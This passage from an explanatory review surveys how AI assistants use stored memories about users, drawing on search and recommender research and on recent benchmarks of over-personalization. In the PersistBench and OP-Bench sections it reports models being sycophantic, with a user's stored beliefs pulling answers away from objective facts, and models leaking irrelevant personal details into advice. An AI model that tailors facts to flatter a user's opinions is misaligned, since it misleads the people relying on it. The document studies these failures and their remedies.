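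Qwen-3.5-27B scored 0.744 with only the needed conversations, 0.603 with a history of five conversations and 0.475 with a history of 200, which is barely better than with no history. A few irrelevant conversations caused just over half of that drop. The researchers didn't report results for the 500-conversation version.

Without any history, GPT-5.4-mini gave suitable answers to 75.9% of the health requests, because cautious general advice often suits someone with a health condition. It managed 7.6% on requests that depend on the user's country, because models tended to assume a Western country. Adding the needed conversation raised its score on these requests to 73.3%. The scores near 0.5 without history therefore don't mean that the models were guessing. All four models are small or fast versions, and stronger ones may do better.

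These results also understate what a good memory could do. An assistant that has already stored "the user is 67" doesn't have to infer Ruth's age from a remark about an old broadcast. Its situation is closer to the last column, although that column supplies only one attribute, without the other facts in a real profile.

### Why retrievers learn to match subjects

Okite and colleagues suggest that retrievers fail on LUCid because of how developers train them. Most modern retrievers learn by *contrastive training*, which shows the model a query, one text that counts as its match and several that don't. A common form of the loss, the number that training tries to reduce, is

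L = −log [ exp(sim(q, z⁺)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(q, z_j)/τ) ].

Here q is the query, z⁺ is the match, and sim is the similarity of two embeddings. The sum in the denominator runs over the match and all the non-matches. The exponential makes every score positive, and the temperature τ sets how much a difference in similarity counts. A smaller τ makes it count more. The fraction is the match's share of the total score. The negative logarithm makes the loss close to 0 when that share is near 1, and the loss grows large as the share approaches 0.

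Suppose there is one non-match and τ is 0.2. If the match has a similarity of 0.8 to the query and the non-match has 0.2, the loss is 0.05. If the similarities are swapped, the loss is 3.05. Training changes the model so that the query's embedding moves toward the match and away from the non-match.

What the model learns therefore depends on which texts its developers pair. Contriever learned from pairs of passages taken from the same document. Such passages usually share a subject, so the model learned to place texts on the same subject close together. A question about exercise and a memory of a civil rights speech would almost never come from the same document, so this training does little to place them close together. Other retrievers learn from questions paired with passages that answer them, but those passages are usually on the question's subject too.

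The researchers present this as a hypothesis and did not test it directly. One test would be to train a retriever on requests paired with the dissimilar conversations needed to answer them and see whether recall improves. The hypothesis can't explain everything, because GPT-5.4-mini and Qwen-3.5-27B, general-purpose models without this kind of retrieval training, also ranked needed conversations below ones that were merely on topic.

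### What a test built to defeat similarity can establish

The researchers chose the least similar evidence and the most similar distractors, so similarity search scores low partly because of the design. LUCid shows that similarity search can fail almost completely, but not how often real requests depend on a conversation about something else. The high PA of earlier benchmarks doesn't establish how common such requests are either, since their designers also chose what to include. Okite and colleagues describe LUCid as a diagnostic test and call for studies of real users.

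The users in LUCid are fictional. The researchers assigned each user's attributes and adapted some conversations to fit, for example by replacing American stores with Nigerian ones. Real people may reveal their age or country more plainly, or in ways nobody would think to include in a test.

The researchers also decided which attributes should affect each answer, and some of their decisions are debatable. One user had asked for a sentence of context with the speed of light and a quick note on how to multiply 12 by 13. When the same user asked who wrote *1984*, the benchmark counted the reply "George Orwell" as wrong because it gave no rationale. In other cases, the researchers assumed that a religion inferred from a passing remark should change a food recommendation, which raises the separate problem of stereotyping.

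The distractors also make one part of the task easier than it would be in practice. Because they reveal nothing about the user, a system could find the needed conversation by looking for any personal information, without judging whether it matters to the request. The rerankers' prompt suggested looking for personal information, but they still missed most of the hard cases. This shortcut wouldn't work on Ruth's profile, where every entry is about her and most are irrelevant to any one request.

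## How search engines and recommender systems decide what to personalize on

Developers of search engines and recommender systems had to choose which facts about a user to act on long before AI assistants had memories. Search researchers asked whether to personalize the results for a query at all, while researchers who built recommender systems, which suggest things like films or places to visit, asked which variables improve the suggestions.

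### Queries where people want different things

Personalizing a query can only help if different people want different results. *Click entropy* estimates this from a search engine's logs. Dou, Song and Wen (2007), in *A Large-scale Evaluation and Analysis of Personalized Search Strategies*, define it as

H(q) = −Σ P(p|q) log₂ P(p|q),

where P(p|q) is page p's share of all the clicks that followed query q. Suppose that of 100 clicks after the query "Google", 98 go to Google's home page and 2 go to one other page. The click entropy is 0.14. If the clicks after "mouse" divide evenly among eight pages, some about rodents and some about computer equipment, it is 3.

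Dou and colleagues tested whether personalization helps more when entropy is high, using 12 days of logs from Microsoft's MSN search engine in August 2006, covering 10,000 users in the United States. They used the first 11 days to learn about each user and the last day for testing. For each test query, they reordered the top 50 results in five ways, merged each new order with the engine's own, and checked whether the pages the user had clicked moved up. A clicked page earns 1 point in first place, 0.84 in second and 0.5 in fifth. The table shows the points as a percentage of the maximum.

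| Method | What it uses | Score |
|---|---|---|
| No personalization | – | 69.5 |
| Own clicks | Pages this user clicked after the same query | 70.4 |
| Similar users' clicks | Pages that 50 users with similar interests clicked after the same query | 70.4 |
| Long-term profile | Topics of all the pages the user visited | 66.7 |
| Session profile | Topics of pages from earlier queries in the session | 66.8 |
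| Both profiles | Long-term and session topics | 68.6 |

The average gain from click histories was small, partly because users had clicked only the top results on 57% of the queries, which left nothing to improve. On queries with entropy below 0.5, the better of the two click methods raised the score by 0.37%, which could be due to chance. On queries with entropy of 2.5 or more, both methods raised it by over 23%.

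All three profile methods lowered the average score, and they made results worse for queries with an entropy below 1.5. The researchers give the example of a sports fan who searches for "office", probably wanting help with Microsoft's software, but whose profile is full of sports pages and so moves sports results up. The long-term profile improved as users' past queries grew to about 70, but its results became more erratic beyond 80, which the researchers attribute to varied needs and noise in the history. They built each profile from everything the user had clicked, whether or not it was relevant to the current query, and they concede that the implementation was crude. The test also favors the engine's original order, because people can't click a good result they never saw.

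Entropy can be high because each person wants a different page or because everyone wants the same several pages. In *Potential for Personalization*, Teevan, Dumais and Horvitz (2010) separate the two cases by measuring the gap between how well a search engine could do by tailoring results to each person and how well it does with one list for everyone. Suppose eight people search for "mouse" and each wants a different one of eight pages. On Dou and colleagues' point scale, the best shared list scores an average of 0.59 and tailored lists score 1, so the gap is 0.41. If all eight people want all eight pages, the entropy is still 3 but the gap is zero.

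Both measures need data from several people who made the same query. Teevan, Dumais and Liebling (2008), in *To Personalize or Not to Personalize*, therefore tried to predict which queries would benefit from personalization. They compared people's explicit relevance judgments with large-scale logs and found that variation in clicks correlated with variation in judgments. But clicks also varied for other reasons, such as result quality and the user's task. Their models used features of the query, its results and its history. The text of the query alone had some predictive value. A blog post about the paper, *To personalize or not to personalize* (2008), lists the best text-based predictors as the query's length, the number of suggested queries and whether the query contained part of a web address.

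### What varied clicks fail to measure

Click entropy measures how much people's choices differ, not how much the best answer differs from person to person. If supporters and opponents of rent control each click articles that agree with them, Ruth's third question has high click entropy, even though the evidence is the same for everyone. Under Dou and colleagues' measure, showing Ruth articles that agree with her would count as a success because she clicked them.

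Low entropy can be misleading too. A rule that personalizes only high-entropy queries would overlook a peanut allergy that 1% of people have, as would the system that asks new users whichever questions most reduce its uncertainty.

### Three places to use context

Recommender systems traditionally predict how a user will rate an item from past ratings alone. *Context-aware* systems also consider the situation, such as the weather, the time or who else is present. For example, such a system could take into account that Ruth wants a film to watch with her young nephew. *Preface to the special issue on context-aware recommender systems* (Adomavicius and Jannach, 2014) summarizes three methods for using context from a 2011 survey by Gediminas Adomavicius and Alexander Tuzhilin.

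- *Contextual pre-filtering* first selects the data that fit the situation, here the ratings of films people watched with children. An ordinary recommender then runs on those ratings.
- *Contextual post-filtering* runs the ordinary recommender on all ratings, then adjusts its list, for example by removing the horror films.
- *Contextual modeling* makes the companion an input to the prediction, so the system learns from data how much a child's presence changes each rating.

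An assistant that retrieves a few memories before answering does something like pre-filtering, and one that receives the whole profile is closer to contextual modeling. In a study that Adomavicius and Jannach describe, Umberto Panniello and colleagues compared these methods with post-filtering and found that none was best overall. Post-filtering and contextual modeling were often more accurate, while a strict form of pre-filtering often gave more varied recommendations. Every method became less accurate when the researchers defined situations more finely, because each situation had fewer ratings.

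### Asking people which variables matter

Collecting ratings across many different situations takes a lot of effort, so it helps to know in advance which variables to include. In *Context Relevance Assessment for Recommender Systems*, Baltrunas, Ludwig and Ricci (2011) asked 33 participants, mostly from computer science departments, to imagine planning a visit to a type of place around Bolzano in Italy, such as a castle or a spa. Participants then judged whether a condition, such as a cold day, would make them more likely to go, less likely, or neither. The survey covered 14 variables and collected 1,524 responses.

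The researchers scored each variable by how much it reduced uncertainty about the responses:

U = [H(I|T) − H(I|C, T)] / H(I|T).

I is the influence a participant reported, T is the type of place, C is the variable, and H is again entropy. If half the responses about castles are positive and half are negative, their entropy is 1. If 90% are positive when the castle is near and 90% are negative when it is far away, knowing the distance reduces the entropy to 0.47, so distance scores 0.53. A variable that leaves the responses evenly split scores 0.

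Distance, available time, crowdedness and knowledge of the area mattered for every type of place. Means of transport, the goal of the trip and the day of the week often mattered less. The importance of some variables depended on the type of place. The rankings for any one type are rough, because 1,524 responses across ten types and 14 variables average about 11 for each pairing of type and variable.

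Baltrunas and colleagues also warn that people tend to exaggerate how much an imagined situation would affect them. They respond that they only needed to know whether a variable had an influence, and that real ratings could later correct the estimate of how large it was. Ruth may likewise say one thing when asked in the abstract whether her age should affect the answers she gets, and another when she reads an actual answer.

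Baltrunas, Ludwig and colleagues (2011) followed up in *Context relevance assessment and exploitation in mobile recommender systems*, collecting 1,272 ratings of 20 places from 20 people. About a quarter of the ratings had no stated situation, and the rest were for situations that were again imagined. The higher a variable had scored in the survey, the more often they asked about it. They used the ratings to build a mobile travel guide, and test users preferred it to a similar guide that ignored context. Because the guide had none of the test users' own ratings, it did better by using their situation without any data on their tastes.

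### What irrelevant variables did to predictions

In *Impact of the Context Relevancy on Ratings Prediction in a Movie-Recommender System*, Odić, Tkalčič and colleagues (2013) tested variables on existing ratings instead of asking people. Their dataset contained 1,465 ratings of 191 films by 84 users, on a 13-point scale. Each rating came with six variables: the month, the year, the day of the week, the viewer's companions, whether it was the film's opening weekend, and whether the viewer would recommend the film.

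For each variable, the researchers calculated the probability of seeing an association with the ratings at least as strong as the observed one if the two were unrelated. They used the Freeman-Halton test, which works even when some combinations of values are rare. The probability was 0.15 for the month and 0.10 for the year, so they classified both as irrelevant. It was 0.02 or less for the other four, which they classified as relevant.

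They then predicted ratings with the formula

r̂ = μ + b_i + b_u + q_i · p_u + Σ b_{u,c}.

The predicted rating is the sum of the average rating μ, an adjustment b_i for the film, an adjustment b_u for the user, the match between the film's features and the user's tastes, and an adjustment for how this user's ratings shift in each current circumstance c. If the average is 8, the film adds 1, the user subtracts 0.5, the match adds 0.5 and a weekend adds 0.3, the prediction is 9.3.

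Predictions were significantly better with the four relevant variables than with no context. They were significantly worse than with no context when only the two irrelevant variables, month and year, were used. They were also worse with all six, so the irrelevant variables more than canceled the benefit of the relevant ones.

A model has to learn a separate adjustment for each combination of user and variable value. The four relevant variables have 14 possible values in total, so 84 users need up to 1,176 adjustments. The month and year have 15 values, so they need up to 1,260. These numbers are close, so the relevant variables probably did better because they carried information, and not just because they gave the model less to learn. But the amount of data matters too. When the researchers attached the adjustments to films instead of users, the relevant variables alone needed up to 2,674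 adjustments, more than the number of ratings, and even with only those variables the model did worse than the one without context.

One of the four relevant variables, whether the viewer would recommend the film, is suspect because it nearly restates the rating and a recommender can't know it before the viewer has seen the film. Baltrunas and colleagues had already complained that some studies found an effect of context only by using features obviously correlated with the rating. The same problem may explain some of the improvement in Odić and colleagues' experiment, but it doesn't affect the finding that the month and year made predictions worse.

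### What carries over to assistants

Irrelevant variables also harm language models, which the PACIFIC experiment found do worse when the prompt includes unrelated preferences. The mechanism is different, though. Odić and colleagues' model learned false patterns from too few ratings, while a language model given one user's profile isn't learning new adjustments and fails because it uses a fact it should ignore.

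The methods for finding relevant variables are harder to transfer to an assistant, because they rely on many people choosing from the same items. A search engine can count how many people clicked a page, and a recommender can compare ratings of one film on weekdays and weekends. An assistant writes a new answer each time, so two users rarely see the same text. Their requests may not recur either. Even in the MSN logs, where queries were short, about 90% of distinct queries were each entered by only one user. If that user clicks only one page, the query's click entropy is zero, even if other people would have wanted different pages.

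A developer can partly get around this by grouping requests, as Baltrunas and colleagues grouped places. "How much ibuprofen can I take for a sore knee?" may be uniquely worded, but many people ask about doses of medicine, and age affects most of the answers. Each group must be narrow enough that the same facts matter for every request in it. A group for all health questions would be too broad, because Ruth's age affects her dose of ibuprofen but not the explanation of how a vaccine works.

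### Choosing facts by the answers they produce

Another approach is to try different selections of facts, score the resulting answers and learn which selections work. *Optimizing User Profiles via Contextual Bandits for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Personalization* (Yuan, Du and colleagues, 2026) does this with a system called PURPLE. In a *contextual bandit* problem, a program repeatedly sees information about the situation, chooses an action and receives a reward, and it learns which actions earn the highest rewards.

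In PURPLE, the situation is a request and 20 of the user's past records, such as old tweets or product reviews. A similarity search fetches these records. The action is to choose five of them and order them. There are 20 × 19 × 18 × 17 × 16, or about 1.86 million, possible actions, which is too many to test them all.

A small neural network therefore gives each record a score between 0 and 1, taking account of the request and the other records. During training, the system draws records at random, with higher-scoring ones more likely to come first. The probability of drawing the ordered list p₁, …, p_K is

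π = Π f(p_k) / (S − Σ_{j<k} f(p_j)),

where f is a record's score and S is the sum of all the scores. Each factor is the next record's share of the total score that remains. Suppose the system must choose two facts for Ruth's ibuprofen question and scores her age 0.6, her nursing career 0.3 and her allergy 0.1. It draws her age first with probability 0.6, and then her career with probability 0.3/0.4, so the chance of that list is 0.45.

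The system draws 32 such lists for each training example. It puts each one in a prompt with the request and gives it to a language model, which doesn't change during training. The reward is the logarithm of the probability that the model assigns to a *reference answer*, usually the text the user really wrote. If the model gives the reference answer a probability of 1% with one list and 2% with another, the rewards are −4.6 and −3.9. The system subtracts the average of the 32 rewards from each reward and divides the result by the rewards' spread. It then adjusts the network so that lists with above-average rewards become more likely and the others less likely. After training, it uses the five records with the highest scores instead of drawing at random.

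Yuan and colleagues tested PURPLE on nine tasks, including tagging films, writing headlines and rewording tweets in the user's style. The open-weight model Llama-3-8B tagged films with 49.6% accuracy when PURPLE chose the five records, compared with 47.2% when similarity alone chose them. The larger Llama-3-70B scored 57.0% with PURPLE and 56.6% with similarity alone. On the three tasks that required longer texts, which are closest to an assistant's work, Llama-3-8B did about equally well with either method, though a smaller model, Phi-4-Mini, did better with PURPLE on product reviews. In a blind comparison of 250 reworded tweets, people preferred PURPLE's version to a competing reranker's 57.2% of the time.

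The experiments also support the idea that some facts are relevant only in combination. When the network scored each record without seeing the others, its accuracy at identifying which paper a researcher would cite fell from 66.2% to 61.3%. On the tweet task, using 10 or 15 of the 20 records generally gave slightly worse results than using five.

The reward is the main obstacle to using this method in an assistant. PURPLE can try 32 lists on one request because it scores them all against a stored reference answer. An assistant seldom has a reference answer, and a real user would see only one of the 32 answers. The researchers acknowledge this limitation and note that they trained PURPLE separately for each task and didn't test it on new ones. People's judgments about which facts matter could supply a different training signal.

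Using the user's own writing as the reference answer also rewards the system for imitating the user. That is appropriate for writing a tweet. But if the reference for the rent question were an answer Ruth had written, the system would learn to select her opinion, because her opinion makes that answer easier to predict. For questions of fact, the reference would have to be a correct answer suited to her circumstances.

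PURPLE also can't select a relevant record that similarity search missed, because it only chooses from the 20 records the search fetched. In LUCid, the needed conversation would often be missing from that list. PURPLE also always selects five records, even when none would improve the answer. Adding an empty list to its possible actions would let it learn when a generic answer is better.

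## Using facts that do not apply to the request

A language model that receives the user's whole profile has to leave most of it alone, and it often doesn't. The resulting over-personalization takes several forms:

- *Irrelevant mention*: the answer brings up a fact that adds nothing, as when advice about ibuprofen refers to Ruth's love of jazz.
- *Narrowing*: the answer covers only things the user already likes. Ruth asks for music for her nephew's birthday party and gets a list of jazz records.
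- *Repetition*: the same fact turns up in answer after answer, so that recipes, travel tips and gift ideas all refer to her nursing career.
- *Cross-domain leakage*: a fact from one part of her life improperly affects an answer about another, as when her divorce colors advice about a friend who has stopped calling.

One answer can have several of these faults. Mentioning an irrelevant fact may only add an unnecessary sentence, but narrowing and leakage can change the advice.

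### Ignore, support or dominate

*How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who likes music with a strong rhythm and asks for audio to help with sleep. The preference and the request are both about audio, so a similarity search can fetch the preference, and the assistant then recommends fast tracks.

An assistant can treat a stored preference in three ways. It should *ignore* the preference if using it wouldn't improve the answer or would mislead the user. The preference should *support* the answer if it helps but general suggestions are welcome too, as with a liking for spicy food when the user asks about restaurants. It should *dominate* if going against it would make the answer wrong or unacceptable, as when a vegetarian asks where to eat. If a user named Ruth asks for help with a Thai menu, the assistant should ignore her love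 of jazz and let her peanut allergy dominate.

Applying a preference too strongly can spoil an otherwise on-topic answer. In one example, a parent who likes high-protein food asked for fresh, healthy dishes for a child who had started to enjoy vegetables, and GPT-4.1 put chicken, tofu, egg, beef or shrimp in every dish. In another, a user who enjoys challenging routes asked for a family drive with children, and the same model suggested an unpaved gravel road and a hike along a wild section of the Great Wall.

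Their benchmark, RPEval, tests whether models choose the right treatment. GPT-4.1 wrote everyday requests for 100 scenarios, such as family trips and gifts, and then wrote preferences to fit each of the three labels. Two people independently labeled about 1,000 of these pairs of requests and preferences. If they disagreed with GPT-4.1's label, they read its reasons and could change their minds. The researchers dropped any pair that remained in dispute, which left 953, so real requests will include more debatable cases than the benchmark does.

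The table shows how often people and models picked the correct label for a single preference. The prompt told the models to decide whether and how the preference applied.

| | Ignore | Support | Dominate |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 86% | 100% | 98% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 84% | 24% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 38% | 78% | 82% |
| GPT-4.1 | 28% | 34% | 96% |
| GPT-5 | 12% | 58% | 82% |

Random guessing among three labels would score 33%. Three of the four models scored lower than that when they should have ignored the preference; they were biased toward using it. All four models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may do better.

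The task is much harder with several preferences at once. People labeled every preference for a request correctly 73% of the time, while the models did so 2% to 6% of the time.

### Whether stronger models do worse

Feng and colleagues conclude that more capable models are worse at ignoring preferences that don't apply, but their table only partly supports this. Scores fall from DeepSeek-V3 to GPT-4.1 to GPT-5, but Qwen2.5-7B, by far the smallest model, has the lowest score.

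The ranking changes when the models write answers instead of choosing labels. With an ordinary prompt, Qwen2.5-7B correctly left out an inapplicable preference 46% of the time, compared with 2% for DeepSeek-V3, 6% for GPT-4.1 and 7% for GPT-5, the newest of the three larger models. But Qwen2.5-7B also followed only 60% of the preferences that should have dominated, while the others followed at least 96%. A model that uses preferences less in general will score better when the right choice is to ignore them, so Qwen2.5-7B's higher score does not necessarily show better judgment.

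Comparisons within a family of models are more informative because the models differ in fewer ways. Pulipaka and colleagues compared a small and a large model in each of two families. Leakage was about the same for both Llama models, but the larger GPT-OSS model leaked more than the smaller one. Reasoning before answering had no consistent effect, lowering leakage from 62% to 50% in Kimi-K2 but raising it from 76% to 91% in Qwen3-235B. The evidence doesn't establish that stronger models are worse, but it gives no reason to expect greater capability alone to solve the problem.

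### The pull of text in the prompt

Language models tend to reuse words that are already in their context, which may explain part of the failure. Feng and colleagues examined one case in which a user who likes a lively home full of people asks for Valentine's Day gifts for a moody cat. When the prompt left out the memory of this preference, words such as "reunion" and "lively" had almost no chance of appearing in the answer. Adding the memory made them much more likely, and the suggestions shifted toward a party. A single case can't show how much over-personalization this tendency causes.

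In *OP-Bench*, Hu, Long and colleagues (2026) looked for a similar effect across many questions by measuring *attention*, the weights that determine how much a model draws on each earlier token as it writes the next one. After they adjusted for length, text from memory received on average more than twice as much attention as the user's question. The pattern held for every type of task they tested. Attention is only indirect evidence of influence, because a token can receive a large weight without changing the answer.

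Hu and colleagues also compared answers written with and without memory. They built user profiles from LoCoMo, a dataset of long conversations among 20 speakers, and wrote questions that can be answered without personal details. Some are unrelated to the user's interests, such as a question about internet protocols from someone who usually talks about cooking. Others, which they call *baiting* questions, are related to the user's interests but not about them. For example, a basketball player asks how a friend who pulled a muscle while jogging can recover.

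Without memory, GPT-4o-mini scored nearly 100% on both unrelated and baiting questions. With a plain similarity search that could fetch five memories, it scored 78% on unrelated questions and 59% on baiting ones. With MemU, a more elaborate memory system, it scored 38% and 37%. The memory systems returned entries even when nothing stored was relevant. Requiring a minimum similarity would block many of those entries, but it wouldn't help much with baiting questions, because the memories MemU fetched for them had an average similarity to the question of about 0.8.

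OP-Bench also measures repetition. It asks related but distinct questions, takes the average cosine similarity s̄ between the answers, and calculates

S = 1 − s̄.

If three answers have pairwise similarities of 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7, S is 0.4. For GPT-4o-mini, S was 0.72 without memory and between 0.54 and 0.63 with it, so memory made the answers more alike. But S can't distinguish needless repetition from consistency. If Ruth asks for a curry, a salad and a dessert, all three recipes should avoid peanuts, even if that makes the answers more similar.

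Across irrelevance, repetition and sycophancy, memory lowered models' overall scores by 26% to 61% relative to their scores without memory. These drops are partly due to how the researchers chose the 1,700 questions. Reviewers compared answers written with and without memory, and kept a question only if they found the answer with memory inappropriate by comparison. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing memory systems, but not for estimating how often memory makes an ordinary answer worse.

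### Leakage from a full list of memories

Pulipaka and colleagues designed PersistBench to test models that have the full list of memories in the prompt. It has 500 samples, each with a request and 4 to 16 memories (10 on average). Of these, 200 test for cross-domain leakage and another 200 test for sycophancy, meaning that a stored belief or trait pulls the model away from an objective answer. The other 100 test whether models use memories that would help, since a model that ignored every memory would otherwise get a perfect score.

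In one leakage sample, the user nearly drowned on a scuba trip and now fears deep water. The user asks for visually stunning documentaries about deep-sea exploration, and models bring up the phobia. In another, a friend has asked the user for some space, in the same words a former partner used to end their relationship. Models treat the trouble with the friend as another breakup. Some judgments about which facts are irrelevant are debatable. Someone who fears deep water might appreciate a short warning, though this user had asked for such films.

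The table shows failure rates for five of the 18 models and the median for all 18. In the last column, a failure means that the model used only some or none of the helpful memories.

| Model | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 4% | 59% | 23% |
| GPT-4o | 13% | 88% | 53% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 18% | 88% | 2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 100% | 4% |
| Qwen3-235B, reasoning version | 91% | 100% | 12% |
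| Median of 18 models | 53% | 98% | 17% |

GPT-4o leaked little but failed to make full use of helpful memories in more than half of the samples. Claude Opus 4.5 leaked only slightly more and missed almost nothing, so a model can avoid most leakage without giving up useful personalization. Across all 18 models, leakage and missed memories were weakly correlated (−0.38).

### What the failure rates measure

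The researchers searched for samples that would make models fail, so these percentages don't estimate how often assistants fail in everyday use. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote a request with a set of memories and then produced variations on it. Three models answered each variation, and an LLM judge scored the answers. A search program used the scores to choose which variations to develop further, favoring those with the worst answers. The researchers then tried the top samples on three other models and removed near-duplicates, which reduced the leakage set from 875 samples to 251. Human reviewers discarded samples that seemed unnatural or didn't fit the purpose of the test. In a check with five models, the samples kept after the trial on other models had a leakage rate 15 percentage points higher than the samples from before the trial.

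The scoring rule also raises the rates. Each model answered every leakage and sycophancy sample three times, and one bad answer counted as a failure. GLM-4.7 leaked in 25% of single answers but failed 47% of samples. It would have failed 1 − 0.75³ = 58% if its answers were independent, but its bad answers tended to fall on the same samples. When only one answer per sample is counted, the median rates across the 18 models are 28% for leakage and 87% for sycophancy, and GPT-5.2's rates drop to 1.5% and 36%.

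The LLM judge was somewhat too strict about leakage. In a check of 52 answers, a human annotator agreed with 68% of the judge's failure verdicts, and the judge flagged 85% of the answers that the annotator considered failures. For sycophancy, the figures were 83% and 81%.

In a control experiment, the researchers took 50 samples of each kind and replaced the memories with ones from other samples. Across the models tested, leakage fell from 4–60% to 2–20%, and sycophancy fell from 59–100% to 6–42%. Most failures therefore require a memory that the model is likely to misuse on that specific request. Real users' memories probably cause failures more often than a stranger's would, since people tend to ask about things they have mentioned before, but less often than memories found by searching for failures.

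In another control, models received no memories and still failed about 30% of the sycophancy samples. Some of those failures may be answers that happened to agree with the user's stored beliefs, which were shown to the judge but not to the model.

Paraphrasing the requests or placing them at the end of conversations of three to five turns changed the failure rates only modestly for most models.

### Inferring the right use from the wording

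One remedy is to work out from the request itself whether the user wants a stored preference to count. Someone who wanted strongly rhythmic music to fall asleep to would probably say so, because it's an unusual thing to want. A plain request for sleep audio is therefore evidence that the preference doesn't apply. Feng and colleagues express this idea with Bayes' rule:

P(i | q, m) ∝ P(q | i, m) · P(i | m).

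Here i is how the user intends the preference to be used, q is the request and m is the memory. The first factor on the right is the probability that a user with that intention would word the request this way. The second is how likely the intention was before the user asked. The symbol ∝ means that each product must be divided by the sum of the products to give a probability. The table works through the sleep example with invented numbers.

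| Intended use | Probability of this wording | Prior probability | Product | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.320 | 75% |
| Support | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.100 | 24% |
| Dominate | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.005 | 1% |

Feng and colleagues don't expect a language model to supply reliable probabilities, so their method, RP-Reasoner, uses rankings:

1. For each intended use, the model considers how a user with that intention would ideally have worded the request, and compares this with the actual wording. It ranks the three uses from the closest match to the most distant.
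2. It ranks the three uses again by how plausible each one is for someone with this preference.
3. The system adds the two ranks for each use and picks the lowest total, choosing at random if there is a tie.
4. The model writes an answer that treats the preference in the chosen way.

Ranking discards the size of the differences. In the sleep example, ignoring the preference ranks first on wording and second on plausibility, while letting it support the answer ranks second and first. Both total 3, so the system would choose at random, even though the probabilities favor ignoring the preference by about three to one.

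Even so, the method helped considerably. With one preference in memory, the share of answers that correctly ignored it when it didn't apply rose from 6% to 70% for GPT-4.1 and from 7% to 72% for GPT-5. Both models still followed every preference that should have dominated.

RP-Reasoner's gains varied much more when memory held several preferences. When none of them applied, GPT-4.1 handled all of them correctly in 63% of its answers, up from 0%. When some applied and others didn't, its success rate stayed at 1%, and GPT-5's rose only from 1% to 4%. Real profiles usually contain such a mixture, as Ruth's does for her Thai dinner.

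The researchers also tried the method on failures collected from a large commercial assistant and report that it resolved about 80% of them. It treated 83% of the individual preferences correctly and got every preference right in 73% of cases. An ordinary prompt scored 55% and 48% on these two measures for the same cases, so part of the success didn't come from the method.

The wording of a request is weaker evidence when users trust the assistant's memory. Ruth may leave her peanut allergy out of a request for a Thai menu because she expects the assistant to remember it. The system then can't tell from her wording whether to ignore the allergy or let it dominate the answer, so it has to rely on the plausibility ranking. The method also looks for how the user intends a fact to be used, which may not produce the best answer. If Ruth doesn't know that ibuprofen carries more risk at 67, she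 has no intention about how the system should use her age.

### Instructions about memory

An easier remedy is to change the instructions in the system prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues wrote a permissive version, with instructions to personalize every response, and a restrictive one, with instructions to ignore memories unless strictly necessary for a correct answer. They had Claude Opus 4.5 write a third version from the judge's grading rules. An optimization program produced a fourth by repeatedly revising the instructions based on examples of answers and the judge's reasons. The optimized version separates directly relevant memories from ones that should affect only tone, and includes a warning not to treat the user's beliefs as facts.

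In their tests on five models, the optimized version had the best overall balance between avoiding misuse and keeping helpful personalization, but the benefit came largely from GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In *Mitigating Over-Personalization in LLMs via Structured Memory*, Hannoon, Zhao and colleagues (2026) tried the same instructions on seven models, not including those two. The table shows the average failure rates on PersistBench.

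| Instructions | Leakage | Sycophancy | Helpful memories missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permissive | 74% | 99% | 19% |
| Standard | 56% | 97% | 23% |
| Optimized | 56% | 92% | 19% |
| Written from the grading rules | 43% | 91% | 22% |
| Restrictive | 28% | 85% | 32% |

The optimized instructions didn't reduce average leakage in these models. The instructions based on the grading rules reduced it without making the models miss more helpful memories, though they had the advantage of describing what the judge would look for. The restrictive instructions halved average leakage, but their effect on helpful memories varied greatly between models. In Gemini 3.1 Pro, they cut leakage from 64% to 4% but raised the share of helpful memories missed from 0% to 47%. A developer therefore can't assume that instructions tuned on one model will work on another.

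Instructions to reason about preferences can also backfire. Feng and colleagues tried a prompt that asked models to analyze the user's preferences step by step before answering. With this prompt, all three larger models used every inapplicable preference in the single-preference test. The prompt ended by asking for a personalized suggestion, which may have encouraged the models to use the preferences they had just analyzed.

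### Filtering memories before the model sees them

A model can't misuse a memory that isn't in its prompt. Pulipaka and colleagues tested a filter that passes on only the memories whose cosine similarity to the request exceeds a threshold. Raising the threshold from 0 to 0.6 cut average leakage from 50% to 0% and sycophancy from 88% to 14%, but it also raised failures to use helpful memories from 20% to 97%. The low leakage at 0.6 doesn't make the filter a success, because the assistant has almost no useful memory left.

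Intermediate thresholds weren't much better. Hannoon and colleagues found that a threshold of 0.5 lowered leakage from 56% to 24% but raised the share of helpful memories missed from 23% to 71%. Under the permissive, restrictive and rule-based instructions, average leakage was two to five points higher with a threshold of 0.25 than with no filter. A weak filter may remove the harmless memories and keep the ones that resemble the request, which the model is most likely to misuse.

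A language model can do the filtering instead. When Pulipaka and colleagues had a small model, GPT-OSS-20B, choose which memories to pass on, leakage fell from 50% to 31%, while failures to use helpful memories rose only from 19% to 27%. This is a much better trade-off than a similarity threshold offers. But sycophancy hardly changed. A stored opinion about a question's subject looks relevant to both the filter and the model that writes the answer.

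Hu and colleagues found a similar trade-off when they tested five ways to filter or condense memories after retrieval. With GPT-4o-mini, some of these methods improved OP-Bench scores by up to 20%, but they often lowered scores by up to 8.5% on LoCoMo's own questions, which test whether the assistant remembers what the user said. The methods that didn't lower LoCoMo scores improved OP-Bench scores by no more than 6.7%.

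### Grouping memories by domain

Hannoon and colleagues kept all the memories in the prompt but grouped them under headings such as health, employment and schedule instead of putting them in one long list. A language model sorted them in advance, so the method adds little work to each request.

All three layouts reduced average leakage across the seven models. Eleven fixed headings reduced it by 5.7 percentage points, although leakage rose in Gemini 3.1 Pro. Letting the sorting model add up to two headings of its own worked best, reducing average leakage by 8.8 points, from 56.2% to 47.4%. With this layout, leakage fell in all seven models, by 14 points in DeepSeek-V3.2 and by about 2 in Llama 3.3, which had little to begin with. Adding subheadings under the eleven fixed headings reduced average leakage by only 4.2 points.

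Unlike filters, the flexible headings did not cause more helpful memories to be missed. The share missed fell slightly, from 23.3% to 20.7%. But nearly half of the leakage samples still failed, and sycophancy stayed at about 95%. The test lists were shorter than many real ones, and headings might help more or less with a longer list.

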